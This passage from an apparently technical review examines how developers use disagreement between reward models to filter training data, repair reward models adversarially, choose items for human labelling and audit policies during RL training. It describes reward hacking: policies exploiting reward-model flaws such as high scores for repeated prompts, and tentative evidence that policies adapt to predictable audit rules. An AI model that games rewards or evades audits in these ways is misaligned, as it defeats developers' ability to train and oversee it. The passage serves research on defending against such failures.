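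A few known answers helped much more. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it had answers to only 1%. For tasks with checkable answers, a developer may therefore gain more from collecting a few answers than from adding another model to the ensemble.

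## Using disagreement to filter training data, direct audits and repair reward models

A few known answers kept training stable in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, but for most tasks trusted judgements are expensive, so developers want to use them where the reward models are most likely to be wrong. Disagreement between the models is an obvious guide to where that is. The cautious rules in the previous section lower a disputed response's score. A developer can instead leave the response out of training, use it to retrain the reward model, ask people to label it, or check it with a more reliable judge.

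### Leaving disputed responses out of training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested a filter as part of a method called RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and two language-model judges rated each one against a rubric, in the simplest version from 1 to 10. The spread of the two ratings is

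(higher rating − lower rating) / (10 − 1).

If the spread is above a threshold, usually 0.30, the response counts as disputed. An undisputed response gets the average of its two ratings, while a disputed one gets the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives a disputed response a value of exactly zero, so it contributes no gradient.

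An invented group of four responses shows the effect. The last two columns give each reward minus the group mean, before the division.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Spread | Average | Plain average | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0.22 | 8 | +1.75 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | 6 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.22 | 4 | −2.25 | −2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.67 | 7 | +0.75 | 0 |

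Training on the plain average makes response 4 more likely, even though one judge scored it only 4 out of 10, and the filter removes this effect.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated responses during training. Training on the plain average of their ratings gave a score of 0.307, below the 0.338 from training on DeepSeek's ratings alone. The filter removed about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347.

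The filtered policy's lead over DeepSeek alone is unreliable. When Liu and colleagues regraded the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, the filtered policy scored 0.322 and the DeepSeek policy 0.332. The scores also varied erratically with the threshold. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the policy scored 0.314 without a filter, 0.301 with a threshold of 0.25, 0.330 with 0.30 and 0.273 with 0.35. For whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 have the same effect, because both remove responses whose ratings differ by three points or more, so the 0.029 difference between those two runs must come from chance in training. That difference is larger than the filter's apparent benefit.

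The full version of RaRE has better support. It also weights each judge by its confidence, which it computes from the probabilities the judge gives to the ratings 1 to 5:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating).

A judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge that puts half on 3 and half on 5 has the same average rating but a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, confidence weighting scored 0.330 without the filter and 0.364 with it, while the better of the two judges alone scored 0.339. This lead remained after the regrading, at 0.355 against 0.332. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

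Filtering alone did little when one judge supplied the whole reward. When GPT-4o-mini's ratings were the reward and both judges were used for filtering, the score was 0.342, compared with 0.339 without a filter. All these results come from one small policy.

In four more runs pairing GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about 25% of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of these higher than DeepSeek had. One prompt was about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the response to say that they should not, but the response said that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

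DeepSeek applied the rubric correctly here. The filter stopped the policy from getting a high reward for the mistake, but it also discarded the low rating that would have discouraged the mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that filtering may remove cases where only one judge correctly flags a safety problem. A developer should therefore read a sample of the filtered responses and, if one judge is usually right about them, use that judge's ratings instead of discarding them.

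### Turning disputed responses into training examples

Filtering leaves the reward model's errors in place, so the policy can exploit them again. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses responses that reward models disagree on to correct the target reward model. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to produce responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. It keeps only responses on which the models disagree far more than they normally do on the starting policy's responses.

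Each of these becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair, and a good ordinary response to the same prompt becomes the preferred one. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then look for weaknesses in the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, the search no longer finds successful examples.

Nobody labels the new pairs by hand, so the method depends on the disputed responses being worse. Bukharin and colleagues checked this on three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges saw about 50 pairs per model and agreed that the disputed response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The models had different weaknesses. One, for instance, gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and another gave them to responses without punctuation.

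Large disagreements were much more informative than small ones. In a synthetic test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on the responses that Adv-RM generated. This is a reason to act on extreme disagreements rather than penalise every small difference, as a variance penalty does. However, Adv-RM searches for responses that the second model scores very low, so disagreements that arise in ordinary training may be less reliable.

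Bukharin and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the repaired reward models. With human preference data, the policies stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, the highest gold score improved only slightly. The repair therefore mainly gives a developer more time to stop training before quality falls.

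An ordinary accuracy test would barely have shown this benefit, since the RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to one another.

The choice of the second model matters even more here than in filtering, because retraining teaches the target to score the disputed responses low, as the second model does. A developer who used the Beaver reward model as the second model, for example, could collect correct refusals as bad examples. Adv-RM also can't find responses that both models overrate, so a failed search doesn't mean that the target has no weaknesses left.

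### Choosing what people should label

A developer who doesn't want to assume either model is right can ask people to label the disputed pairs. Choosing the most informative items to label is called active learning. It is meant to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels than random selection needs.

Disagreement between models should be a better guide to which comparisons need labels than a single model's uncertainty. A model may give each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred because people are evenly divided, in which case another label adds little information. It may also give 50% because it was trained on too few similar examples. Several models can help separate these cases. If two models both predict 50%, the variance of their predictions is zero. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which prediction is closer to the truth.

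Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement within an ensemble of 417-million-parameter reward models to choose which of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries to train on. At each step, they drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and revealed the human label for the pair on which the models' predictions varied most, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Across five training seeds, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. Choosing the pairs about which the ensemble's overall prediction was least certain did no better.

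To find out why, the researchers needed to know the ensemble's true error on each pair. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth when labelling data for new ensembles. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error, so the ensemble already predicted many of the high-disagreement pairs well.

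Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each reward model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the reward models similar to one another. Training each model on a different random half of the data made no significant difference. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models from different pretraining runs disagree more than those that share one, which makes the explanation plausible.

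Gleave and Irving didn't test an ensemble with different pretraining, so other explanations remain possible. They studied only summarisation, where most pairs may be about equally informative. They also chose from a fixed set of pairs, and newly written pairs might have separated the models better.

Recent work hasn't settled the question. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) measures disagreement between several small networks that take their features from one frozen language model, so its ensemble members share even more than Gleave and Irving's did. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that no method did better with active selection than with random selection on simulated control tasks with human labels.

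Oh and colleagues also found little benefit when they chose pairs by the policy's uncertainty and the size of the predicted reward difference. Their selection method made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The one exception was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, which lost much of its accuracy on standard benchmarks in some runs with random selection but not with active selection.

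Random selection can also help people find errors that all the models share, which Afrin and Shihab proved can't be detected from scores alone. If people label only the pairs on which the models disagree, they will rarely see these errors. A random sample includes pairs on which the models agree, so it gives people a chance to notice them.

### Checking disputed responses during training

A more reliable judge can also check some responses while the policy is still training. Wang and colleagues tested such audits on their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, with the Qwen proxy supplying the reward for every unaudited response. An audited response instead received

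gold score − F × max(0, proxy gap − tolerance),

where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was the gap that 90% of the starting policy's responses stayed below, so ordinary differences between the proxy and gold scores rarely led to a fine.

For a response with a gold score of 0.5 and a gap one point above the tolerance, the reward is −4.5 if F is 5 and −49.5 if F is 50. A 20% chance of an audit with the smaller fine gives the same expected fine as a 2% chance with the larger one, so in economic theory the two should deter a risk-neutral offender equally.

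Random audits selected responses regardless of their scores. Targeted audits checked every response whose Qwen proxy score exceeded its Llama proxy score by more than a fixed threshold, which the researchers set so that 5% of the starting policy's responses would qualify. Two Gemma 4 judges then compared each trained policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Audits | Responses audited | F | Win rate over the starting policy |
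|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random, without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every response, without a fine | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent mild fines worked better than rare severe ones. Across the three random conditions with a fine, a tenfold increase in audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to large fines making training unstable, because a few heavily fined responses can dominate a training update.

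Frequent audits also bring more gold scores into training, which could improve the policy even without deterrence. At an audit rate of 5%, gold scores alone added 1.4 points to the win rate, while gold scores and the fine together added 4.3 points, so the fine helped at that rate. The study did not test a 20% audit rate without the fine, so the cause of the improvement there is less clear.

Random audits at 5% raised the win rate by 0.28 percentage points per thousand audits, and targeted audits raised it by 0.26. This comparison slightly disadvantages targeting, which used more audits, because each additional audit tends to add less. Increasing random audits from 5% to 20% added only half a point for about 46,000 more checks. The targeted policy's win rate was 2.3 points higher than with 5% random audits, but the interval of −1.0 to 5.3 includes zero.

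Random audits check a predictable share of responses, but the targeted rule checked 8.2% instead of the intended 5% because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. The study also found tentative evidence that policies may adapt to a predictable audit rule.

The same study also tested using the lower of the two proxies' scores as the reward. The win rate fell to 61.4%, below the result without audits, and responses grew to an average of 728 tokens. Using the second proxy to choose which responses to audit worked much better. Audits also add information from the gold model, which the minimum of two proxies can't provide.

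A developer without a gold model would need another source for these checks. Each run generated 307,200 responses, so auditing 5% of them meant about 15,000 checks. At five minutes each, the time Gleave and Irving assume for a human comparison, human reviewers would need nearly 1,300 hours. At this scale, a developer would need an exact checker or an expensive language-model judge, and the judge's errors would influence the policy.

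### Keeping another reward model for evaluation

Filtering, repair and audits have the same drawback as ensembles. Once a developer uses a second model to decide what the policy learns from, that model is no longer held out.

This applies to a filter even if the second judge never supplies a reward. The policy learns only from responses that both judges rated similarly, so the filter partly causes the judges' later agreement. In Adv-RM, the second model's low scores determine which responses become bad examples, and the repaired model learns to score those responses low too. Later agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been before the repair.

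Wang and colleagues used the Gemma judges because the audits had made the gold model part of training. The policy with targeted audits had an average gold score no better than that of the policy without audits, but the Gemma judges rated it the best of the policies with partial audits.

RaRE's results show how an evaluator can favour a policy it helped train. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader. It gave almost the same score to the policy trained with its own ratings (0.339) and the one trained with DeepSeek's (0.338). GLM-5.3-Flash, which had no part in training either policy, scored them 0.308 and 0.332.

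A developer should therefore assign the models' roles before training. One supplies the reward, another identifies disputed responses, and at least one more is reserved for evaluation. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which compares ways of choosing pairs to label, uses two public reward models only to judge the results. But both are built on Llama 3.1, so they may share errors from pretraining.

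The reserved model can also lose its independence without being used in training. If the developer tries several filter thresholds and keeps the policy that this model scores highest, its errors affect which policy is chosen. The developer should choose thresholds and checkpoints with a different model or a separate set of human judgements, and use the reserved model only once those choices are final.
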